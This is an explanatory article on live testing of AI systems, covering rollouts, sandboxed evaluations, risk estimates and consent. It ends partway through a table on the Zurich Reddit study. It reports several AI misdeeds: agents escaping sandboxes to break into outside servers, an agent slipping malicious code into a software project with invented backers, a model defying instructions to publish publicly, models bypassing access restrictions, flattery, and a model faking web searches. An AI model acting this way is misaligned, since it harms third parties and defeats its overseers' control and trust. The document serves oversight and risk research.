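# Live Testing of AI Systems on Real Users and Production Infrastructure: Risk Assessment, Checks and Oversight

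## What live testing is and how it differs from laboratory testing and release

Live testing means trying out an AI system that its developer does not yet consider finished, in conditions where it can affect real people or working computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company tried an update to its chatbot ChatGPT on a small number of users, took their approval as a good sign, and released the update to everyone. The company said it began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that, earlier that month, AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

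A trial of an AI system is live if the system can reach users of the product, third parties or production systems while the trial runs. Calling the trial a "beta" or planning to keep it inside the company does not change this. OpenAI meant its chatbot trial to involve the public and its hacking evaluation to involve nobody outside the company, but both were live tests. Third parties are people or organisations that neither use nor operate the system. Production systems are the ones people rely on for actual work, as opposed to copies that engineers build for testing.

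In a laboratory test, nobody outside the developer relies on the model's answers. Before each ChatGPT update, for example, OpenAI runs what it calls offline evaluations, in which it gives the new model prepared sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation and scores the answers.

### Agents, training runs, evaluations and sandboxes

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it carry out a task in many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. When a chatbot makes a mistake, it gives someone a bad answer, but an agent can act on the mistake itself, for example by sending an email or running a program.

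Models acquire much of their behaviour in training. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent attempts tasks by taking actions, so a training run can interact with the outside world long before there is a product to test. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a research environment in which some workloads had no internet access, while others, including training runs, could fetch web content through a controlled cache.

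An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In cybersecurity, the usual format is the capture-the-flag exercise. Evaluators hide a piece of data, the "flag", in a simulated network and ask the agent to break in and retrieve it. They normally run the exercise in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because agents need software to work with. OpenAI's sandbox had an internal service that supplied software packages so that agents would not have to get them from the public internet. In July 2026, the agents got out through a flaw in this service.

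Released models also carry safeguards: standing instructions, monitors, and classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests or actions. Evaluators often switch some of these off to learn what the model could do for someone who got past the filters, and therefore how strong the filters need to be. A test with the filters on mostly measures how good they are. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations. In the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models kept their built-in safety training, although the company sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions without it.

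The drawback of testing without safeguards is that a model runs with the fewest restraints when its developer knows least about it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges this, but says that testing this way is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and that the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Even a model already on sale can therefore be the subject of a live test, because with its filters off it is a different system from the one customers get, and no developer regards the unfiltered version as a finished product.

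### The forms of live test

The most common form of live testing on consumer products is probably the A/B test, in which the company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. OpenAI runs these tests after offline evaluations, safety checks and hands-on trials by staff. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test exposes users who receive the new version and anyone affected by what those users do on its advice. Users can stop using the product, but only the company can withdraw the version. Even a test on a small share of users can reach many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a test on one per cent of them would reach five million.

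In an invited beta, people apply or agree to try a product they know is unfinished. Anthropic began one in August 2025 with Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* warned applicants that attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and that the agent may follow them. In Anthropic's own trials, such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. The company launched the beta anyway, arguing that internal testing cannot reproduce the variety of real browsing. It asked for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

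Those testers had more control than the subjects of an A/B test. They could withdraw the agent's access to any website, and the agent was supposed to ask before it bought or published anything. The people they corresponded with and the owners of the websites the agent visited had no such controls, so even a test with volunteer testers exposes some people who did not agree to take part.

A staged rollout starts with a small share of users and expands step by step if no problem appears. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome Release Notes* record a staged rollout to 1,000 users on 26 August 2025, 10,000 on 16 September, everyone left on the waiting list on 29 September, and all subscribers to the company's Max plan on 24 November. Each step exposes more people, and the developer decides whether to pause or turn back. Some developers commit in advance to a stop rule, a condition under which the test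 must halt. Anthropic said only that it would expand access as its safety measures and its confidence grew.

A staged rollout can be less effective as a safety measure if the product changes between stages. Anthropic switched the extension's default model twice during those three months, and by November users could approve a plan and let the agent carry it out without further requests for permission. The experience of the first thousand users was therefore only partial evidence about what later users received. Stages also help only if they last longer than a fault takes to appear. OpenAI started rolling out its April 2025 update on a Thursday and finished on Friday, but the problem was not clear to the company until Sunday, and the full rollback then took about 24 hours.

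Shadow running exposes people least, because the system receives real inputs and computes its answers but nobody acts on them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, where software analysed 13,802 chest X-rays taken in June and July 2024 while its findings stayed hidden from clinical staff. Stopping the trial would not have changed any patient's care, and the hospitals ran it as a service evaluation, for which they needed no formal ethical approval. Patients were still exposed in that the software processed their images, and they gained no direct benefit. If the software had spotted a tumour that a radiologist missed, no doctor would have seen the finding in time to act on it. Medical researchers call this a "silent" trial,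 and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for conducting one. Shadow running is a borderline case of live testing, and it becomes fully live once anyone acts on the answers.

Companies also test unfinished AI systems on their own production infrastructure. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an AI system inside a company may be able to run code on its servers, start training runs and modify production systems, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. Such trials expose employees, as well as customers whose data or service depends on those machines. The company's engineers can end the trial if they notice something is wrong, but customers generally have no way of knowing that it is taking place.

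Training or evaluation with internet access exposes the most people, because an agent could reach anyone online. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access in July 2026 so that they could download tools and the test would match what a human attacker can do. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code but could not switch off the agent. AISI switched it off within about an hour of its first alert, three days after the behaviour had begun.

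Evaluators have since narrowed this kind of access. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can stop a test without waiting for a person. It detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets online, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

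### Sandboxed evaluation, internal deployment and release

A sandboxed evaluation is a laboratory test for as long as the sandbox holds. Internal deployment is defined instead by who may use the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when the tool is not yet operational, and from external deployment to customers or the public. An internally deployed system may or may not be under live test, depending on whether its developer considers it finished and on what it can affect. Release here means that the developer offers the system to outsiders as finished, normally with its safeguards on. Release ends the trial, though people can still be harmed afterwards.

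These boundaries are not always clear in practice. Software companies traditionally call a version "beta" when outsiders try it before the final release, but Google kept that label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009. A better guide is whether the developer still has to make a decision that depends on what happens to users. By this criterion, Claude for Chrome was a live test even when it reached every Max subscriber, if Anthropic was still using their experience to decide whether its defences were good enough for general availability. A service that millions use daily, and that its owner is not considering withdrawing or holding back, is a released product even if it is still labelled "beta".

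The opposite problem arises with a finished product that its developer changes every week. ChatGPT had been out for years when OpenAI released the flattering update, and the company had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of the underlying model in about a year. In such cases it makes sense to assess each version rather than the product. An update is unfinished until the company decides to keep it, so trying it on users before that decision is a live test, even in a mature product. A company that works this way may be running live tests almost constantly.

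A sandbox can also be left open by mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. OpenAI reported a similar misconfiguration in tests that Irregular ran on its models. Anthropic distinguishes this from a sandbox escape, in which a model exploits a flaw to get out. The distinction matters for deciding what to repair, but makes little difference to the organisation whose systems are accessed.

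These were live tests from the first run, even though the developer intended them as laboratory tests, and they had none of the precautions that people take when they know a test is live. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and a later search found a fourth from January. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

A definition based on reach is hard to apply in advance, because a developer whose sandbox has an unknown flaw cannot know that its test is live. This drawback is due more to what agents can do than to the definition's wording. Once agents can find flaws that their developers have missed, a sandbox makes outside effects less likely but cannot rule them out. It is therefore sensible to plan an evaluation around what the agent could reach if the sandbox failed.

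A model that only staff use can still affect people outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, during evaluations and ordinary work by employees, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal. Still, limiting a model to employees controls who gives it instructions but does not protect the owners of the websites it visits. Outsiders also can't count on a pre-release review to catch such a model, because it may never be released. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to publish. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it remains an open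 question whether the European Union's AI Act covers systems that stay inside the company.

A ChatGPT user, a volunteer with a browser extension and the maintainer of a software project are therefore in very different positions when a test goes wrong. Their protection depends on who must approve the test beforehand, who monitors it and can stop it, who is told afterwards, and who pays for the damage.

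## What risks a live test creates and when they are justified

Developers test live because they expect to learn things from real use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Whether a test is justified depends on how much harm it is likely to do and to whom, and on whether the developer could learn the same thing more safely.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI calls gradual release "iterative deployment". In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do most human work, to arrive in one jump. On that view it made sense to treat early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to need, and OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks the way to make the next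 one safe is to learn from the current one. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Laboratory tests miss problems that real use reveals.
2. Early release exposes few people.
3. The developer will notice problems and correct them.
4. What the developer learns is worth the harm done along the way.

OpenAI's experience supports the claim about laboratory tests. About two years after opening its models to outside developers in 2020, the company reported that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more serious example, involving an OpenAI model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post results only on Slack, a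 workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules require entrants to post on the public site GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, gives more general reasons for live testing. Standard tests may cover only known abilities, and they can't easily reproduce the setting in which people will use a model. Some consequences, such as lost jobs, can't be seen by examining the model alone.

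There is also good evidence that models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest commercial model from each company did better than its predecessors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found a clearer gap when GPT-5.2 classified its own conversations. The model labeled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

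It is less clear how much this changes behaviour. Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test, which does not show that they act differently when they do. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that a test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, since a model that detects the test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing seems to be at stake. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

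In a live test, an agent that mistakes a real network for a simulated one may do damage it would otherwise avoid, so an exercise that looks artificial but has internet access is especially dangerous.

A developer may not need live users to find the problems that laboratory tests miss. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply, which no user ever received. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replays as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. The method would have caught "calculator hacking" before release, a fault in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched for something. Replay also correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases where its frequency changed substantially, compared with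 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

Replay has limits, though. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. An agent's work is also harder to replay, because hundreds of its actions may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would risk causing the harm that evaluators want to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools. When they showed an AI judge a real run beside a simulated one, it picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Laboratory tests still miss things, but those gaps justify less live testing than they used to. A developer that has old conversations should replay them before running a live test.

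Whether early exposure is small depends on the developer's choices, since even one per cent of ChatGPT's users is millions of people. Robert Trager, who researches AI governance at Oxford, told Fortune in 2025 that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. A developer can limit a bigger change to a smaller group, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used the model internally and then offered it to a small set of customers. Use by a small group can still be risky. Inside Anthropic, the model worked as an autonomous agent and had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, such as tampering with safety research.

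OpenAI presents its long-running model as an example of noticing and correcting problems. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so the low severity was partly luck.

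Correction can also come too late. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected in Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before the developer has fully dealt with it. In a mild example, OpenAI closed the contest entry quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those came from an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating.

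Mollen adds that testers may not be able to find out whom they harmed, and so cannot repair the harm. He also doubts that anyone can fix a language model as easily as a toaster. OpenAI's retraining suggests that a developer can do a fair amount to fix its own model, but a school or government department testing another company's model can only change how it uses the model or stop using it. A developer also has to recognise a fault before correcting it, and early users of the flattering ChatGPT update liked it.

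Whether the learning is worth the harm depends on what would have happened without the test. If the company was going to release the update to everyone that week, trying it on a few people first prevents harm. If it would otherwise have waited, or relied on replay, the test adds harm. OpenAI's argument is much stronger in the first situation. Mollen also points out that companies increasingly keep what they learn about AI to themselves, so people can bear the risk of a test without sharing in the knowledge. OpenAI published what it learned from its long-running model, but did so voluntarily.

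Gradual release does not protect against harms so severe that even one occurrence is too many. OpenAI says that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, and that it would probably test those models in secure settings and might then limit them to trusted users.

### What an assessment of one test has to estimate

The general case for gradual release cannot settle whether a given test is acceptable. For that, the developer needs estimates specific to the test:

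- Kinds of harm: a chatbot can give dangerous advice or reveal private information. An agent can also delete files, spend money or break into a server.
- Number of people exposed: for a chatbot, this is mainly the users who receive the new version. For an agent, it is everyone the agent could reach, including if its sandbox failed.
- Vulnerability: flattery that merely annoys one user may endanger another who is in a mental health crisis. A random sample of millions will contain such people, and the developer usually cannot tell who they are. Sometimes the choice of site decides the matter. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* cites trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, whose residents are in a poor position to refuse.
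- Time to detection: a crash is obvious within minutes, but a wrong medical answer may take weeks to do visible damage.
- Time to stop: this runs from the first alert to the last harmful reply or action, and includes nights and weekends.
- Reversibility: an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can make people forget a published secret.
- Harm to third parties: these people give no ratings and file no support tickets, so the developer may hear from them late or never.

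### Working out the expected harm

For a chatbot, the expected number of people harmed is roughly the daily harm rate multiplied by the number of users and the number of days before the test stops. Suppose an update reaches a million people and harms one in 10,000 per day, or 100 people a day. If the company notices after three days and needs one more to withdraw the update, 400 people are harmed. If it takes two weeks to notice, 1,500 are. Faster detection can therefore reduce harm as much as a smaller test.

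The harm rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If five million people each sent ten messages to a model with GPT-5.4's calculator fault, 850 replies would be affected at the rate Williams and colleagues predicted, but 17,600 would be affected at the rate they later observed.

Often a beta ends with no known harm at all, and it is tempting to conclude that the rate is zero. Suppose each user independently has a probability p of coming to harm. The chance that n users all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

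n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After a beta with 10,000 people and no observed harm, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 30,000 of 100 million users would be harmed. The true figure may be far lower, but the beta does not rule out 30,000.

This bound assumes that the developer would have recognised any harm. If it notices only one case in ten, the bound is ten times higher, and the figure for 100 million users becomes 300,000. The bound also assumes that harm to one user is independent of harm to another. If the 10,000 testers work for 100 companies, and a fault affects either everyone at a company or nobody, the test effectively has only 100 subjects. The bound is then about 3%, or three million of the 100 million users.

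Detecting rare faults takes very large samples. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it, and it would take 30 million conversations without the failure to bring the upper bound on its rate down to one in 10 million.

A staged rollout lowers the total harm because the developer can detect a fault before most people receive the update. Suppose that an update harms one user in 10,000, that the developer recognises one harm in ten, and that it withdraws the update at the end of any stage in which it has recognised a case. The chance that the update passes a stage of n people is then about e^(−n/100,000).

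| People added at this stage | Harmed if the stage goes ahead | Chance that it goes ahead | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 98,890,000 | 9,889 | 0.0015% | 0.1 |

In total, about 43 people would be expected to come to harm, compared with 10,000 if the developer had sent the update to all 100 million at once and could not withdraw it before the harm occurred. This benefit is lost if the developer dismisses the first complaint as a coincidence.

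Staging does much less to reduce rare harms. If the same update harmed one user in 10 million, immediate release would harm 10 people on average and the staged rollout would harm 9.9, because the fault would almost certainly go undetected in the first three stages. This hardly matters if the harm is a wrong sum, but if it is a death, the developer needs another way to find the fault before the rollout begins.

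### Why the sum fails for agents

Agents can harm people who aren't users, so multiplying a harm rate by the number of users can underestimate the risk of a live test. That calculation gives zero for the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, which had no users, but agents acted against outsiders in 10 of its 122 runs. An agent's potential for harm depends on what it can reach and how long it keeps running. A single run that gets malicious code into a popular software project could affect more people than a beta with thousands of testers.

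Runs of the same agent are less independent than users are, because they share the same model, usually the same instructions, and any flaw in the sandbox. Suppose a sandbox has a 5% chance of containing a flaw the agent can exploit, and every run will exploit it if it exists. Across 1,000 runs, the expected number of escapes is 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A clean record in one sandbox is also weak evidence of how the next model will behave. OpenAI's earlier models had not got past the sandbox in the NanoGPT contest, but that did not show what a more persistent model would do.

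A persistent agent is more likely to get around a restriction, even if it is no better at any single attempt. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an agent that gives up after ten attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, while an agent that makes 1,000 attempts succeeds about 63% of the time. The attempts are not really independent, because the agent learns from its failures, and this probably makes the persistent agent more dangerous than it would be if they were independent.

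A more useful calculation separates the chance that a model attempts a harmful action from the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* estimates both. For a single test, the assessor can multiply the two probabilities by the damage a successful attempt would do to get the expected damage. If the chance of an attempt is the AI Security Institute's 10 in 122 and controls stop nine attempts in ten, 1,000 more runs would produce about eight incidents. Depending on the agent's access, all eight might be minor, such as annoying a website owner, or one might be a major break-in. An average hides this difference, so it makes sense to start from the worst damage the agent could do and cut its access until that damage is tolerable.

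### Van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments

Numbers alone do not show whether it is fair to impose a risk on someone. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed 16 conditions for introducing technologies whose effects nobody yet knows well. He started from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are uncertain. By the time the effects are clear, society may depend on it too much to change course. Van de Poel therefore proposed introducing such technologies gradually, as deliberate experiments held to ethical standards.

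He adapted his standards for technology from medical research. He sorted the articles of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US rules on human subjects under the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He thought informed consent alone was not enough, partly because nobody can identify everyone a technology may affect. He required only that experimenters can reasonably expect some social benefit, not that benefits outweigh risks, because experimenters do not yet know enough to weigh the two.

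In the table, conditions 1 to 7 concern avoiding harm, condition 8 doing good, condition 9 responsibility, conditions 10 to 13 autonomy, and conditions 14 to 16 justice. The chatbot test is a hypothetical A/B test of a ChatGPT update with the calculator fault, which actually appeared with GPT-5.1. The agent test is OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model.

| Condition | Chatbot update | Long-running agent |
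|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Not met: replay would have revealed the fault | Partly met: existing evaluations had missed the behaviour |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Weak: users cannot rate a search that they wrongly think took place | Partly met: OpenAI began to monitor whole sequences of actions only after the incidents |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met: the company can restore the old version | Met: OpenAI paused access |
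| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Met if the share of users is small | Doubtful: the agent got out of its sandbox |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual scaling up | Met if each stage is long enough | Met: access was limited before and after the pause |
| 6. Flexible set-up without lock-in | Met | Met |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Probably met | Probably met at this scale |
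| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Modest | Stronger: the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry |
| 9. Clear division of responsibilities | Met if someone has the duty to stop the test | Unclear: OpenAI does not say who could order the pause |
| 10. Subjects know about the experiment | Users often do not know which version they have | Staff presumably knew, but contest participants did not |
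| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | None | None |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Only through ratings and complaints | Staff gained more control after the pause, outsiders none |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Only by leaving the product | Outsiders could not |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable subjects | Difficult, because the company cannot identify them | Little sign of vulnerable subjects |
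| 15. Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Fairly good: users may later get a better product | Mixed: outsiders had no say, though some used the agent's method |
| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | Corrections do not undo decisions based on bad answers | Nobody could undo the publication |

Van de Poel treats each of the 16 conditions as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, so a test may be acceptable without meeting all of them. The company can easily fix the chatbot test's main failing by replaying old conversations first and then trying the update on a few thousand people. The remaining risk is then small, and most of it falls on people who use the product.

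The agent test is harder to judge. OpenAI did well on the conditions about scaling up and stopping. The harm seems to have been slight, but that was because the agent published a training method. The same hour of searching could have ended with an agent publishing private data, and the people affected would have had no warning and no way to opt out. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains van de Poel's paper, mentions a distinction between a priori control, which relies on anticipating problems, and a posteriori control, which people exercise once the technology is in society. Gradual release relies heavily on a posteriori control. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose faults build up over days, but controls have to be in place beforehand for an agent that can do damage in a minute.

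Both tests fail the condition of democratic approval, which van de Poel offers as a collective substitute for individual consent. He was writing about technologies such as nuclear power, and a public vote on each weekly update would be impractical. Instead, a public body could approve a class of tests with fixed limits. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, and Mollen asks how employees can meaningfully opt out of a system being tested in their own workplace.

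Mollen mentions philosophers who object to this approach because they think calling every new technology an experiment makes the word meaningless. The objection has less force here, since an A/B test is an experiment in the ordinary sense.

### What developers' safety frameworks cover

AI developers publish frameworks for assessing the risks of their most advanced models, but these deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence.

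OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also addresses new risks of severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The framework would not cover a chatbot that wrongly claims to have looked something up, because the harm is not severe enough.

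A reasonable argument for this narrow scope is that a company can correct many ordinary faults after they appear but has to prepare for a catastrophe in advance. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They argue that sabotage by an AI system, unlike hallucination (the tendency of models to make things up), can be difficult to respond to without significant preparation.

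Developers address other harms elsewhere. Anthropic leaves them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and into other measures, including its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, but mainly large-scale campaigns such as election interference, and OpenAI describes its approach to them as exploratory. A usage policy sets rules for how customers may use a model, but neither it nor the Model Spec provides a way to work out how many people a test will expose or how quickly someone can stop it.

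The harms that catastrophic thresholds exclude are mostly ones a live test is likely to cause, such as bad advice, flattery that feeds a delusion, a leaked address, a deleted folder, or the loss of a week of an unpaid maintainer's time. These harms can add up to a great deal without crossing such a threshold. If an update cost each of 100 million people $20, the total would be $2 billion, but the losses might not count as a single incident.

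Agents that act on other people's systems are a borderline case. OpenAI counts a model's actions as loss of control if the model acts on its own and a person doing the same thing would be committing murder, assault, extortion or theft. Stealing passwords might qualify, but spamming a volunteer project would not. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* excludes "honest mistakes", which could include an agent attacking a real company because its instructions say it is in a closed exercise.

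The frameworks also assess models rather than tests. OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. The same model can be fairly safe in a beta with 1,000 volunteers and dangerous in an evaluation with open internet access, and a capability assessment will not capture the difference. A company can comply fully with its framework and still test an update on five million people without estimating how many it will harm.

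## Consent from users and from people outside the test

It can be wrong to impose even a small risk on someone who has not agreed to it. Medical researchers therefore ask for informed consent, which means that a person learns what a study involves and what could go wrong, is free to refuse, and agrees to take part. The volunteers for Claude for Chrome applied after being warned about the risks, which came fairly close to informed consent.

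Companies often rely on something weaker than informed consent. Users who accept terms of service agree to a contract, usually before anyone has designed the test. Companies that give notice tell people about a test but give them no say in it. An opt-out lets people leave, but the company enrols everyone who does nothing, including users who were never told about the test. Debriefing, in which researchers explain a study afterwards, can correct false beliefs but comes too late for anyone to refuse to take part.

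### Why ethics review rarely covers a company's own product

In the United States, the main federal rules on research with people are called the Common Rule. The health department and 15 other federal departments and agencies published the current version in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Researchers covered by the rule must normally get informed consent from subjects and advance approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the ethics of studies. A board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Health Information & the Law, a legal reference site, describes minimal risk as no more than people generally face in daily life or routine examinations.

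According to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the Common Rule covers human research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by" a federal department or agency, regardless of how risky the research is. A company that pays for a test of its own chatbot is usually not covered. It could come under federal rules if it took a government grant for the work or tested a medical device. Even then, the Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company that only wants to know which version of its product people prefer can argue that its test is not research.

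The extra protections for children are narrower still. According to the eCFR, they apply only to research that the health department conducts or supports, so they do not cover a 15-year-old in a company's A/B test. A psychologist with a federal grant usually has to take a plan to a review board before showing 200 students two versions of a message, while a company can show two versions to five million people without outside review.

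### Three tests on people who did not know

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the study, which tested whether moods spread online without direct contact. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. One experiment hid some of the positive posts by a user's friends, and a parallel one hid some of the negative posts. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

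People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. These averages do not show how people who were already depressed reacted. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English qualified for the experiment, including children and people in a crisis.

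Kramer and his colleagues wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts, and that this amounted to informed consent. They reasoned that the study protected users' privacy because software counted the words and no researcher read anyone's posts. But users also had reason to object to Facebook altering their feeds to see whether their emotions would change.

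Two of the three researchers were at Cornell University, whose IRB decided the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Responding to criticism of the study, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, confirmed in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. He defended the decision to publish, but was concerned that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

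Researchers at the University of Zurich consulted an ethics committee, but this made less difference than one might expect. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who make them reconsider. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three versions of the system, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. One received only the post. Another also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a second model from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge chose one. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

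| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI with a personal profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
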